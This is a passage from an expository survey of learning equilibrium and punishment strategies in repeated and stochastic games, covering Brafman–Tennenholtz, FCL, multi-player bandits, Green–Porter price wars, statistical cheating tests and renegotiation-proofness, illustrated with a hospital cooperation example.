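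## Proofs for unknown games: learning algorithms that punish deviation

CAOS works for agents that share a prior and cannot affect one another's rewards. But agents often have less information. They may not know the game's payoffs, which may also depend on what other agents do. An agent that wants to deter free riding must then learn what cooperation is worth and how to punish free riders while it is already playing with agents that may free ride.

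An agent also has more ways to cheat in an unknown game. Besides taking the wrong action, as it could in a known game, it can deviate in how it learns, for example by skipping its share of the exploration or by sticking to one action until the others have adapted to it. The threat therefore has to make agents keep to a learning algorithm, a rule that chooses an agent's next action based on everything it has observed.

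Most research on learning in games does not address this problem. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the standard question is whether players who start without knowing the payoffs eventually reach an equilibrium of the one-period game. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to whether agents gain by running the prescribed algorithms.

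### Learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat the choice of algorithm as a move in a game between the agents' designers. A pair of algorithms (π, ρ) is a learning equilibrium if neither agent can raise its long-run average payoff by switching to another algorithm while the other agent keeps to its own. For agent 1 this means

U₁(M, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(M, π, ρ) for every game M and every alternative algorithm π′,

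and the same must hold for agent 2. Since the inequality covers every game with the given actions and range of payoffs, the agents don't need the common prior that CAOS requires.

Payoffs in any finite number of periods don't affect a long-run average, so these agents are in effect perfectly patient. Cooperation no longer requires a discount factor above some threshold, because a single round of cheating adds nothing to the average and any permanent loss lowers it. But an algorithm can then meet the definition even if it takes a billion periods to learn anything or to punish anyone.

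Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore define an efficient learning equilibrium, which sets a time limit T. After T periods, each agent's average payoff must be within a small tolerance ε of what it would get in a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. If an agent deviates at any point, its average gain T periods later must be no more than ε, except with a small probability of failure. T may grow only polynomially (as a fixed power) in the number of actions k, 1/ε and the inverse of the failure probability. They reason that an agent is hardly irrational to deviate if it gains from doing so for an exponentially long time.

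They prove that such an equilibrium exists under perfect monitoring, which here means that each agent sees the other's payoffs as well as its actions. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Explore. Agent 1 plays its first action k times, then its second k times, and so on, while agent 2 keeps cycling through all its actions. After k² periods, both have seen the payoffs from every combination.
2. Compute the target. Both agents work out a Nash equilibrium of the game they have uncovered, using a shared rule to choose if there are several, and play it from then on.
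3. Punish. If one agent departs from this plan, the other gives up on its own payoff and tries to minimise the offender's, using minimax punishment.

For the two hospitals, exploration takes four months. The target is then mutual free riding, since that is the only Nash equilibrium of their game, so the agents learn quickly and end up at their baseline. To get cooperation, Brafman and Tennenholtz change the target to the outcome with the highest total payoff and let the agents pay each other. The hospitals would both contribute and earn 3 each, with no payments. In a less even game, the best outcome might give one agent 8 and the other 0, when each could secure 1 by itself. A payment of 4 leaves both with 4, and both then have something to lose. (The proof sketch sets the payment at half the total gain, which is too little when one agent loses heavily from the best outcome. Splitting the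 gain equally always works.)

### Punishing an agent whose payoffs are unknown

Minimax punishment requires the punisher to know the offender's payoffs, and an agent that deviates during exploration can keep some of them hidden. Brafman and Tennenholtz solve this by having the punisher assume, optimistically, that every combination of actions it has not yet seen would give the offender the lowest possible payoff. The punisher plays the strategy that would most limit the offender's payoff if this were true, and recalculates that strategy whenever play reveals a new payoff.

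In the hospital example, both contribute in the first month and only A contributes in the second, so B has seen A earn 3 and then 0. In the third month A is supposed to free ride while B contributes, but A contributes again, so B doesn't see what A would earn by free riding. B then punishes A by no longer contributing. It assumes A would earn 0 from free riding, so it expects A to get 0 whatever A does.

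If A now free rides too, it earns 1, and B learns this. But B still assumes that A would earn 0 by free riding on a contributor, so it calculates that it can hold A to 0.75 by contributing a quarter of the time. Instead, A earns 5 the first time it free rides while B contributes. B sees this, corrects its model and never contributes again, which holds A to 1. A could have avoided revealing the payoff of 5 by always contributing, but then it would have averaged only 0.75.

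In general, an offender can hide a payoff from the punisher only by never collecting it. As long as the offender avoids untested combinations, the punisher's model is accurate for every combination played, and the offender gets no more than its true minimax payoff on average. When the offender tries an untested combination, the punisher learns the payoff, and this can happen at most k² times.

The time limit in the proof is polynomial but too long to be useful in practice. The proof divides the punishment into blocks long enough for averages to be reliable. For two actions, payoffs of up to 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives blocks of at least 8 billion periods. An actual punishment would probably take effect far sooner, as it does in the example.

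### When an agent sees only its own payoffs and the other's actions

The equilibrium can fail to exist if agents see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games in which agent 1 chooses top or bottom and agent 2 chooses left or right:

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
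| Bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In Game 1, agent 2 does better on the right whatever agent 1 does, so the only equilibrium is bottom right. In Game 2, agent 2 does better on the left, and the only equilibrium is top left. Agent 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so it has to infer which game it is playing from agent 2's behaviour.

Suppose the agents are playing Game 2 and agent 2 behaves as it would in Game 1. Agent 1's algorithm must be able to settle on bottom right in case the game is Game 1, so it settles there. Agent 2 gets 10 instead of 9, and agent 1 gets 1 instead of 6. Agent 1 cannot deter this by punishing agent 2, because it would then also punish an honest agent in Game 1.

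The result rules out a general solution but leaves special cases open. If the agents always receive identical payoffs, each knows the other's payoff from its own. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that agents in such games can play at random for long enough to try every combination of actions, then repeat what they played when the payoff was highest, without seeing each other's actions.

### Surviving an early mistake

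A learning equilibrium need only deter agents from deviating first. It can still collapse after a mistake, much as a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, illustrate this with two games, A and B. The column agent knows which one they are playing and the row agent does not. Each agent can choose a, b or n:

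| | Game A: a | Game A: b | Game A: n | Game B: a | Game B: b | Game B: n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 1, 0 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| n | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents alternate between a and b, starting with a. Each therefore earns 1 and 5 in turn, an average of 3 in either game. If an agent's payoffs ever break this pattern, it plays n forever. A deviating agent can then average at most 1, so the algorithms form a learning equilibrium.

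If both agents play n by mistake in the first period, both receive 0. This breaks the pattern, so both play n forever and earn nothing, even though neither cheated. The algorithms are also no longer in equilibrium, because in game A the row agent could earn 1 per period by switching to b.

A robust learning equilibrium must remain a learning equilibrium no matter how the agents behaved in the first T periods, for every T. Ashlagi and colleagues also consider monitoring faults that eventually stop, such as wrong information about what happened. They prove that a family of bidding algorithms for repeated first-price auctions is robust to both problems, even though bidders learn only the winning bid and how many bidders made it. They do not give a general method for making a learning equilibrium robust.

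### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

The schedule of k² periods works because one table describes the whole game. In a stochastic game, actions also change the situation the agents face next, as when today's catch affects next season's fish stock. A short schedule can no longer test everything, so agents have to keep exploring while they cooperate and punish.

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, construct a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric stochastic games. In a symmetric game no player has an advantage, so if two players swap strategies, they swap average payoffs as well. The agents play the game to its end, restart it, and try to maximise their average payoff per round. Their algorithm, FCL, uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. For each other agent j, an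 FCL agent estimates three values:

- Vc, what j gets when everyone cooperates;
- Vd, the most j can get by cheating while the others cooperate;
- Vr, the most j can get while all the others try to keep its payoff down.

The agents cooperate by learning the joint behaviour with the highest total payoff and taking turns in the different roles. Taking turns matters when that behaviour gives the players unequal payoffs. In one of the test games, each player gets −1 if both cooperate, but if one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 10. Two players who alternate between these roles average 3.5 each.

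If j cheats, the others punish it for K rounds, where K is

(Vd − Vc)/(Vc − Vr), rounded up.

This is the no-cheating condition for perfectly patient agents. The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the loss from each round of punishment. For the hospitals, K = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. A hospital that cheats and is then held to 1 for a month averages 3, the same as if it had cooperated. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one extra round of punishment made the algorithm considerably more robust in practice. A second month of punishment would lower the cheating hospital's average to 2.33.

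*Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) proposes an even more lenient rule. The agent retaliates only if a deviation has substantially lowered its own payoff, and it stops once the offender is worse off than it would have been by complying. The offender's payoffs are often uncertain, so this leniency can prevent needless cycles of punishment.

Random exploration can also cause false alarms, because an agent that tries an unusual action looks like it is cheating. FCL agents avoid this by sharing the seed of a random number generator, so they all know when to explore. They must also explore rarely enough in the long run, because an agent can't carry out a punishment while it is exploring.

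Jacq and colleagues prove that the estimates converge and that FCL is then a learning equilibrium. The proof assumes that agents see all actions and payoffs, that they can communicate, and that only one of them deviates. It gives no bound on how long learning takes, so it lacks the polynomial guarantee of Brafman and Tennenholtz.

Jacq and colleagues tested FCL against two selfish learners, one using Q-learning and one using a policy gradient (which adjusts behaviour directly towards higher reward). They used four small matrix games and four grid games, with 20 runs each. Neither selfish learner ended up with a higher average score against FCL than another FCL agent did. In rock-paper-scissors, FCL could only punish by playing at random forever, which gave every player an average score of 0.

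They also tested a game in which three players divide a cake. Sharing gives each player 1/3, but a single player that robs the others gets 1/2. A Q-learning agent facing two FCL agents learned to share. These results agree with the theorem but test it only lightly, since a learning equilibrium has to withstand every possible algorithm. Jacq and colleagues chose naive opponents to show how FCL handles defectors, and neither opponent was designed to find weaknesses in it.

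### Maximising an agreed measure of welfare

Without symmetry, taking turns may not produce a fair outcome, so the agents need another target. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché (2020) propose that the people who deploy the agents agree beforehand on a welfare function, which combines the agents' payoffs into one number to maximise. This could be the sum of the payoffs, although the parties may well disagree about which function to use. A learning equilibrium that maximises the agreed function is called "welfare-optimal".

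Their construction assumes each agent can check whether the other's action is the one the agreed algorithm would have produced. The two agents divide time into blocks. At the start of each block, each agent checks whether the other complied throughout the previous block. If so, it uses the first part of the new block to improve its estimate of the cooperative policy and the rest to follow that policy. If not, it does the same with a punishment policy for one block, then returns to cooperation.

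The theorem requires that punishment leave an agent worse off than cooperation would, that the learned policies approach their true values fast enough, and that the share of time spent learning shrink toward zero. It also requires ergodicity, which roughly means that the effects of past actions fade, so no mistake is irreversible. Clifton and Riché call this unrealistic assumption perhaps the most important shortcoming of their framework for real agents.

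The punishment may also be too short. The proof calculates an agent's payoff in a block that begins with cooperation as if the agent cooperated throughout, but the agent could cheat for the whole block before the other agent responds. If a hospital's payoff from free riding were 6 instead of 5, it could cheat in one block, receive 1 in the next, and average 3.5 when the blocks are about equally long, more than the 3 it earns from steady cooperation. FCL's formula would require two rounds of punishment in this case. The theorem's conditions do not seem to rule this strategy out, so the construction probably needs longer punishments when the gain from cheating is large.

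If agents cannot inspect each other's policies, they have to infer cheating from behaviour. Clifton and Riché's algorithm L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat") fits two explanations to the other agent's recent actions. One is the sequence of policies that a cooperative learner would have gone through, and the other is whatever sequence fits best. L-TFT repeatedly resamples the recent observations and compares how well the two explanations predict them. It punishes the other agent if the cooperative explanation does clearly worse.

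In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate, while an L-TFT agent and an ordinary selfish learner ended up defecting against each other. Clifton and Riché also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and each player gets 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. Two L-TFT agents learned to collect only their own coins. A selfish learner did worse against L-TFT than against a copy of itself, but L-TFT also received very low payoffs.

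Clifton and Riché needed a fair amount of tuning to get these results. When two routes to a coin were equally good, L-TFT could misclassify the unexpected one as defection, so they trained the agents to keep their behaviour varied. They give no equilibrium theorem for L-TFT. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) builds the statistical test into the theory of the repeated game.

### Punishing by collision

The threat takes a different form when agents compete for the same options. For example, several radios may share channels of unknown quality, and if two transmit on the same channel at once, both transmissions fail. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, model this as a bandit problem with M players and K arms, in which players who choose the same arm get nothing that period. Their total reward is highest when they spread out over the M best arms,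 but each player would like to keep the best arm for itself.

If players abandon an arm whenever somebody keeps colliding with them there, a selfish player can collide with them on purpose and soon have the arm to itself. The others therefore have to keep using the contested arm, even when this lowers their own reward. The algorithm must also be fair. If each player kept the first good arm it found, a selfish player would cut its exploration short to claim the best one, so Boursier and Perchet have the players rotate over the good arms.

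When players can observe collisions, they can also use them to send messages. A player sends a 1 by deliberately colliding with the receiver and a 0 by staying away. A third player can tamper with a message by causing extra collisions, but it cannot undo a collision, so it can only turn 0s into 1s. The receiver therefore repeats every message back to the sender. If the third player changes 1001 to 1101, the receiver sends back 1101. The third player cannot change this back to 1001, so the sender notices the tampering.

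Players might also lie about their observations. In Boursier and Perchet's algorithm SIC-GT, everyone reports to two leaders, who discard the highest and lowest report for each arm and check that their information matches. If anything is wrong, all players begin a punishment that lasts for the rest of the game. The punishment has to be collective because nobody knows who the culprit is.

Choosing arms at random would be a poor punishment. With three players and four arms whose average rewards are 0.9, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1, each player earns an average of 0.45 by rotating over the three best arms. If two players switch to choosing at random to punish a selfish third, they leave the best arm free with probability (3/4)² ≈ 0.56. The selfish player can then stay on that arm and earn 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.51, which is more than it earned by rotating.

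Boursier and Perchet's punishers choose the better arms more often. Each picks arm k with a probability of at least

1 − (γμ̄/μₖ)^(1/(M − 1)), or zero if this is negative,

where μₖ is the arm's average reward, μ̄ is what each player earns under cooperation, and γ = (1 − 1/K)^(M − 1). In the example, each punisher picks the best arm at least 47% of the time and the second-best at least 8%. The offender then earns at most γμ̄ ≈ 0.25 on any arm.

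The result is an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no deviation raises a player's expected total reward over T periods by more than ε. A selfish player can still gain by skipping some exploration or manipulating the opening phase. But ε grows only about as fast as log T, while the total reward grows in proportion to T, so the gain per period becomes negligible in a long game. Under SIC-GT, a player that causes another a large loss also loses a fixed share of that amount, up to ε. Boursier and Perchet leave open whether the punishment can be made subgame perfect.

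They also show where the approach fails. If a player sees only its own reward, it can't distinguish an arm that someone else occupies from one that never pays. An algorithm that works well must abandon worthless arms, so a selfish player can occupy the best arm and wait for the others to leave. If arms have different values for different players, a player can exaggerate how much it needs its favourite, and no algorithm can both reach the best overall assignment and remain an approximate equilibrium. When these differences are small, Boursier and Perchet can still prove a guarantee, but for a less efficient assignment in which the players take turns choosing first. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) describes a later algorithm that resists selfish players when collisions reduce rewards without wiping them out.

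### Adding a threat to ordinary learning algorithms

The algorithms above have punishment built in. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) measures how far standard methods are from a learning equilibrium by the rationality ratio, which is the most an agent can get by deviating divided by what it gets by complying. Across games, the ratio has no upper limit for fictitious play, in which an agent responds as well as it can to how often the other agent has played each action, or for regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past.

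In Bajaj and colleagues' example for fictitious play, two agents that both follow the algorithm earn 6 and 10. If the second agent instead always plays one particular action, the first adapts, and the second agent's payoff rises to a number that can be set arbitrarily high. The first agent also gains, from 6 to 9, so the ratio measures the temptation to deviate, not the harm to the other agent.

Bajaj and colleagues repair both algorithms by adding a fixed exploration schedule and a permanent minimax punishment for deviation. Fictitious play is predictable, so the other agent notices a deviation at once. Regret matching is random, so the other agent has to compare action frequencies over increasingly long blocks. In one test game, an agent earned 25.3 by complying, 99.3 by exploiting ordinary fictitious play, and 1.2 by trying to exploit the repaired version.

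The repair works if complying gives an agent at least the payoff it could get by deviating while the punisher sticks to its single most damaging action. It makes agents keep to the algorithm but doesn't improve the outcome. In the hospitals' game, both hospitals still free ride under repaired fictitious play, and each gets a payoff of 1. Bajaj and colleagues also confirm that the approach depends on monitoring, since in some games every algorithm has an unlimited rationality ratio if agents cannot see each other's payoffs.

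### When agents see only their own payoffs

In a wind farm, each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, and a turbine's controller may know only its own settings and output. A learning algorithm is completely uncoupled if it uses only the agent's own past actions and payoffs. Such algorithms can find the outcome with the highest total payoff when every agent runs them. Shah and Marden (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that any completely uncoupled algorithm that achieves this can be exploited.

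Their theorem concerns finite interdependent games, in which any group short of all the players can always change the payoff of somebody outside it. No completely uncoupled algorithm F satisfies both of these conditions:

(a) In every such game, if all players follow F, it leads them only to combinations of actions that maximise the sum of their payoffs.

(b) In every such game, no player can raise its long-run payoff by unilaterally switching from F to another completely uncoupled algorithm.

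The proof uses a simple trick. The deviating player keeps running F but feeds it false payoffs, which preserve the order of the true ones and change their sizes. The other players see exactly what they would see if the false payoffs were real, so by condition (a) the group maximises the sum that includes them. Shah and Marden apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1 deviates:

| Player 1, player 2 | True payoffs | Player 1's false payoff | Sum that F maximises |
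| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.8, 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Defect, defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

If both players follow F honestly, they cooperate and get 0.5 each. With the false payoffs, F leads them to the third row, where player 1 gets 0.8 and player 2 keeps cooperating but gets 0. Player 2 could secure 0.2 by defecting, but F does not fall back to defection, because in some other game the best outcome for the group gives player 2 a payoff of 0, and player 2 cannot tell that game from this one.

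A player may be able to gain an advantage without falsifying its payoffs. In one existing algorithm of this kind, a parameter controls how reluctant an agent is to settle for a low payoff. Shah and Marden show that if one player's parameter is twice the other's, its payoff gets double weight in the sum that the group maximises. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and exploitation by the more reluctant player scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so that player ends up exploiting the other.

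Condition (a) is very demanding, and part of the impossibility is unrelated to monitoring. In some games, the outcome with the highest total payoff gives one player less than it could secure alone, so that player would leave even if everyone could see everything. Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced side payments for this reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, both players prefer cooperation to what they can secure alone, so the threat of punishment would be enough to keep them cooperating if they could see each other's actions and payoffs. Shah and Marden suggest that algorithms which let players communicate or coordinate may be more robust, because completely uncoupled players cannot detect a deviant.

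## When cheating is hard to detect and punishment is costly to carry out

Agents often see only imperfect signs of cheating and may mistake bad luck for it. Under grim trigger, one such mistake permanently ends cooperation.

### What false alarms do to a permanent fallback

Suppose the two hospitals each get 3 a month from cooperating and 1 from the baseline, with a discount factor of 0.95. Neither cheats, but each month there is a chance q that something looks like cheating and sets off the fallback. Let V be the value of cooperating, expressed as an average per month. This month is worth c. Next month the hospitals are still cooperating with probability 1 − q, and otherwise they are at b forever:

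V = (1 − δ)c + δ[(1 − q)V + qb].

Solving for V gives

V = ((1 − δ)c + δqb)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

Without false alarms, V is 3. It falls to 2.68 if the monthly chance of a false alarm, q, is 1%, and to 2.03 if q is 5%, which removes almost half of the gain from cooperating.

Noise also weakens the deterrent. Let p be the chance of an alarm in a month when a hospital really does cheat. Cheating then raises the risk of the fallback only from q to p, and the hospital has only V − b to lose. The no-cheating condition becomes

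(1 − δ)(d − c) ≤ δ(p − q)(V − b).

For the hospitals, where d is 5, this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + p − 2q). Perfect monitoring (p = 1, q = 0) gives the earlier threshold of 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.95, p only has to exceed 2q by about 5 percentage points, so patient hospitals can deter cheating with an alarm that misses most of it. The formula subtracts q twice because false alarms both narrow the gap between p and q and reduce what a cheat can lose.

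### Punishing for a limited time

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so a low price may mean either that a rival has secretly sold more or that demand was weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger price, all firms return to their baseline output for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

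If the fallback lasts K periods, the value of cooperating is

V = b + (1 − δ)(c − b)/(1 − δ + q(δ − δ^(K+1))).

As K grows, this approaches the value under a permanent fallback. A shorter fallback reduces the loss from each false alarm, but the fallback must still be long enough to deter cheating.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Hospital A has promised to toss a fair coin for each of its ten patients a month to decide who gets the new drug. If it free rides, it gives each patient the new drug with a probability of only 0.2. Hospital B, whose own conduct is visible, sees how many of A's patients got the new drug and starts the fallback if there were too few:

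| B starts the fallback if the new drug went to | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a cheat | V, permanent fallback | Shortest fallback that deters | V, shortest fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no patients | 0.1% | 11% | 2.96 | 14 months | 2.98 |
| at most 1 | 1.1% | 38% | 2.66 | 4 months | 2.93 |
| at most 2 | 5.5% | 68% | 1.98 | 2 months | 2.82 |
| at most 3 | 17% | 88% | 1.47 | 3 months | 2.36 |

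A temporary fallback is better in every row, and makes the most difference when false alarms are common. Under the best rule in the table, the fallback is rarely triggered but then lasts more than a year. This fits the economist David Pearce's explanation of his work with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Pearce explains that punishing in more situations but less severely usually wastes more of the gains, because the wider set of situations is less effective at distinguishing good behaviour from bad.

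In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Each firm knows that its rivals have no reason to, so it can infer that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, cheating would become profitable. They also earn more overall if they forgo some profit in normal periods, since they then need fewer or shorter price wars.

Economists had often read price wars as a sign that a cartel was failing, and some concluded that regulators need not intervene. Green and Porter showed that price wars can instead be part of a cartel that works. In one of their numerical examples, a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

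### Testing for cheating when play is random

The first rule in the table works well only against the type of cheating it was designed to catch. If B reacts only when no patient gets the new drug, A can give it to one patient every month and never trigger the fallback. B needs a test that is harder to evade.

In *Test-then-Punish*, Aymeric Capitaine, Antoine Scheid and colleagues design such tests for players who have agreed to choose at random in fixed proportions. The players see one another's choices but not the probabilities behind them. If A gives the next patient the standard drug, it may have tossed a fair coin as agreed, or it may be cheating. Only a choice that the agreement never allows would prove a deviation, so the players cannot use ordinary grim trigger. Instead, they test statistically whether each player is keeping to the agreed proportions. If the test rejects this for any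 player, everyone switches permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game.

The first version is a running test. The players keep a score for each player, starting at 1, and after every choice they multiply it by

(how often the player has made this choice so far)/(how often it promised to make it).

The observed frequency is adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. An honest player's score has no tendency to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches x is at most 1/x, however long the game lasts. With N players, the group punishes once any score reaches N/γ, which keeps the total chance of ever punishing by mistake to at most γ.

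For two hospitals and a γ of 5%, the critical score is 40. Each patient counts as one period. If hospital A has given the new drug to 15 of its first 30 patients, its score is 0.22. If it has given the drug to only 6, its score is 58 and the fallback begins. Even if the entire 5% risk of a false alarm fell on the first day, cooperating would still be worth 2.9. A 5% risk every month reduces that value to 2.03.

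Small deviations may escape the running test, but they gain the player little. For deviations larger than a tolerance ε, Capitaine and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected time to detection. The limit includes a term proportional to 1/ε⁵, so halving ε makes that term 32 times as large. If players are patient enough, the strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, but slower detection requires more patience.

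However, the proof covers only stationary deviations, in which a cheat picks different proportions and sticks to them. The score depends on a player's whole history, so a player can build a good record and then exploit it. If A never used the new drug, its score would pass 40 after 9 patients. If A first treated 1,000 patients in exactly the promised proportions and then stopped using the drug, it could treat about 125 more before its score passed 40. The equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because after some histories a player has a reason to cheat.

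The second version is a batch test. The players divide the game into blocks of equal length and, at the end of each, compare how often a player made each choice with the agreed proportions. If the difference is too large, the permanent fallback begins. Otherwise, they discard the data and start again, so good behavior in earlier blocks cannot offset cheating in a later one.

This test works against any deviation, because any sequence of choices that passes contains each choice about as often as promised and so earns the player about as much as honest play would. The player can still gain a little by deviating within the test's tolerance, or by making its most profitable choices early in the block, when discounting reduces their value less. The result is close to a subgame perfect equilibrium, except after some histories that are unlikely to arise when everyone complies.

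But the batch test does not limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole game. Suppose B checks blocks of 100 patients and reacts if the share receiving the new drug is outside 35% to 65%. An honest hospital has only a 0.18% chance of failing on any one block, but over 400 blocks it will more likely than not fail at least once. Capitaine and colleagues prove that if the agreed play is random and the tolerance is not too wide, a wrongful punishment eventually happens with probability 1. It usually comes too late to have much effect on discounted payoffs, but they suggest the running test for players who dislike risk or care about fairness.

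The batch guarantee also requires extremely patient players. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million periods. Players must value a payoff one block later at no less than 99.4% of the same payoff today. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but shorter blocks may work in practice.

### Dropping sellers that promise too much

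A learner can also use a statistical fallback against the options it chooses between. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024) consider a platform that recommends one of K sellers to each visitor. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees information about each option, or arm, before choosing. Here the arms are the sellers, who supply that information themselves and exaggerate because each wants as many recommendations as possible. With standard algorithms, all sellers exaggerate until they look about equally good, and the platform's regret grows in proportion to time.

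Suppose first that the platform knows how a seller's features translate into expected reward. It recommends the seller that promises the most, and keeps two totals for each seller: the reward promised by the features it reported, and the reward actually received. After n recommendations of a seller, the platform drops it permanently if

total promised > total received + 2√(n log T),

where T is the number of rounds. The last term allows for bad luck. With 10,000 rounds, a seller that exaggerates by 0.5 each time would last for about 150 recommendations, ignoring noise. One that exaggerates by 0.1 would last for about 3,700. A truthful seller has at most a 1/T² chance of being dropped by mistake.

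If the platform doesn't know how features translate into reward, sellers can distort what it learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the platform doesn't need an accurate estimate of this relationship. It makes a separate estimate for each seller, so that no seller can get another dropped, and compares a pessimistic estimate of what the seller promised with an optimistic estimate of what it delivered. The platform has to judge each promise by the estimate it held when the promise was made, because its latest estimate is chosen to best fit the seller's reports to the rewards received and could hide the exaggeration.

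Truthful reporting is an approximate equilibrium under this mechanism, since the number of recommendations a seller can gain by misreporting grows at most roughly with √T. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the threat "mutually destructive" because carrying it out also hurts the platform, which loses a seller that may be the best choice for some visitors. If the platform drops every seller, it earns nothing from then on.

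Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated five sellers that adjusted their reports over 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds each. LinUCB, a standard algorithm, did better than the grim trigger mechanism at first, when the sellers were truthful. By the end, LinUCB did almost as badly as choosing at random, while the mechanism performed about as well as at the start. Sellers still misreported their features under the mechanism, but this had little effect on its choices. The theory assumes that sellers never understate their value, although understating can help a seller. In their example, a seller that is best only half of the time passes as the best all of the time by occasionally understating its value.

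### When everyone would rather resume cooperation

Subgame perfection ensures only that no agent gains by refusing to punish on its own, but agents that can talk may agree to refuse together. A hospital that expects to be forgiven can cheat for a payoff of 5 one month and return to a payoff of 3 the next.

Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows how renegotiation can undermine cooperation in a two-period game. Players cooperate in the first period because cheating would lead to the worse of two equilibria in the second. Cooperation is worth 4 to each player in the first period, and the better equilibrium is worth 3 to each in the second. If the players can talk again before the second period, they will choose the better equilibrium whatever has happened. Cheating then has no consequences, so each player can get at most 3 in each period, and both are worse off than if they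 couldn't talk.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) makes this a formal requirement. A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never all strictly prefer to switch to what it prescribes after a different history. *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (Bernheim and Ray, 1989) independently proposes the same condition. Grim trigger fails it because, once someone has cheated, both hospitals would rather continue as if nobody had. Playing the baseline forever satisfies it, since doing so involves no threats.

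The threat of a whole-group collapse fails for the same reason. In the stricter version of CAOS, one report of cheating sends every member to solo play, although they would usually all gain by restarting. Green and Porter's price wars seem even harder to sustain, because every firm knows that nobody cheated. If the firms could meet after a low price, they would have strong reason to call off the price war.

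### Making the offender pay

Shortening the punishment is not enough. A two-month fallback wastes less than a permanent one, but both hospitals would still rather skip it.

Excluding only the offender wastes less than ending cooperation for everyone, but the remaining members may still want the offender back. In the two-month drug example, cooperation was worth 1.029 to each hospital when three cooperated and 1.0096 when two did. Two hospitals that had expelled a third would therefore gain by readmitting it the next time they had a drug to test.

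Farrell and Maskin's solution is a punishment that benefits the other player. They show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a pair of payoffs if, for each player, there is a pair of actions with two properties:

- the player gets less than its cooperative payoff, even if it responds as well as it can;
- the other player gets at least its own cooperative payoff.

After cheating, the players use the offender's pair of actions for a limited time and then resume cooperation. If the offender refuses to comply, the punishment starts again. The other player has no reason to end the punishment early.

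In the hospitals' prisoner's dilemma, a hospital that cheats does penance by contributing for a month while the other free rides, so the offender gets 0 and the other gets 5. The offender gains 2 in the month it cheats and loses 3 in the next, so one month of penance deters cheating if δ is at least 2/3. The offender accepts the penance because refusing would gain it 1 now but delay its return to a monthly payoff of 3. Two months of penance lower the required δ to about 0.58. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) with showing that the ability to renegotiate does not increase the patience players need to sustain mutual cooperation in this type of game.

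The same idea would work for shared exploration. Suppose a new drug arrives every two months, and the hospitals share results without the safeguards of CAOS. An offender could do penance by trying the new drug alone and sharing the result. It would then get its baseline of 1.00, while its partner would get 1.06, more than the 1.0096 from cooperating. An offender gains 0.0504 by cheating once and loses 0.0096 in each round of penance, so it would take six rounds to deter very patient hospitals. Returning to solo play for six rounds would deter cheating equally well, but the partner would lose too.

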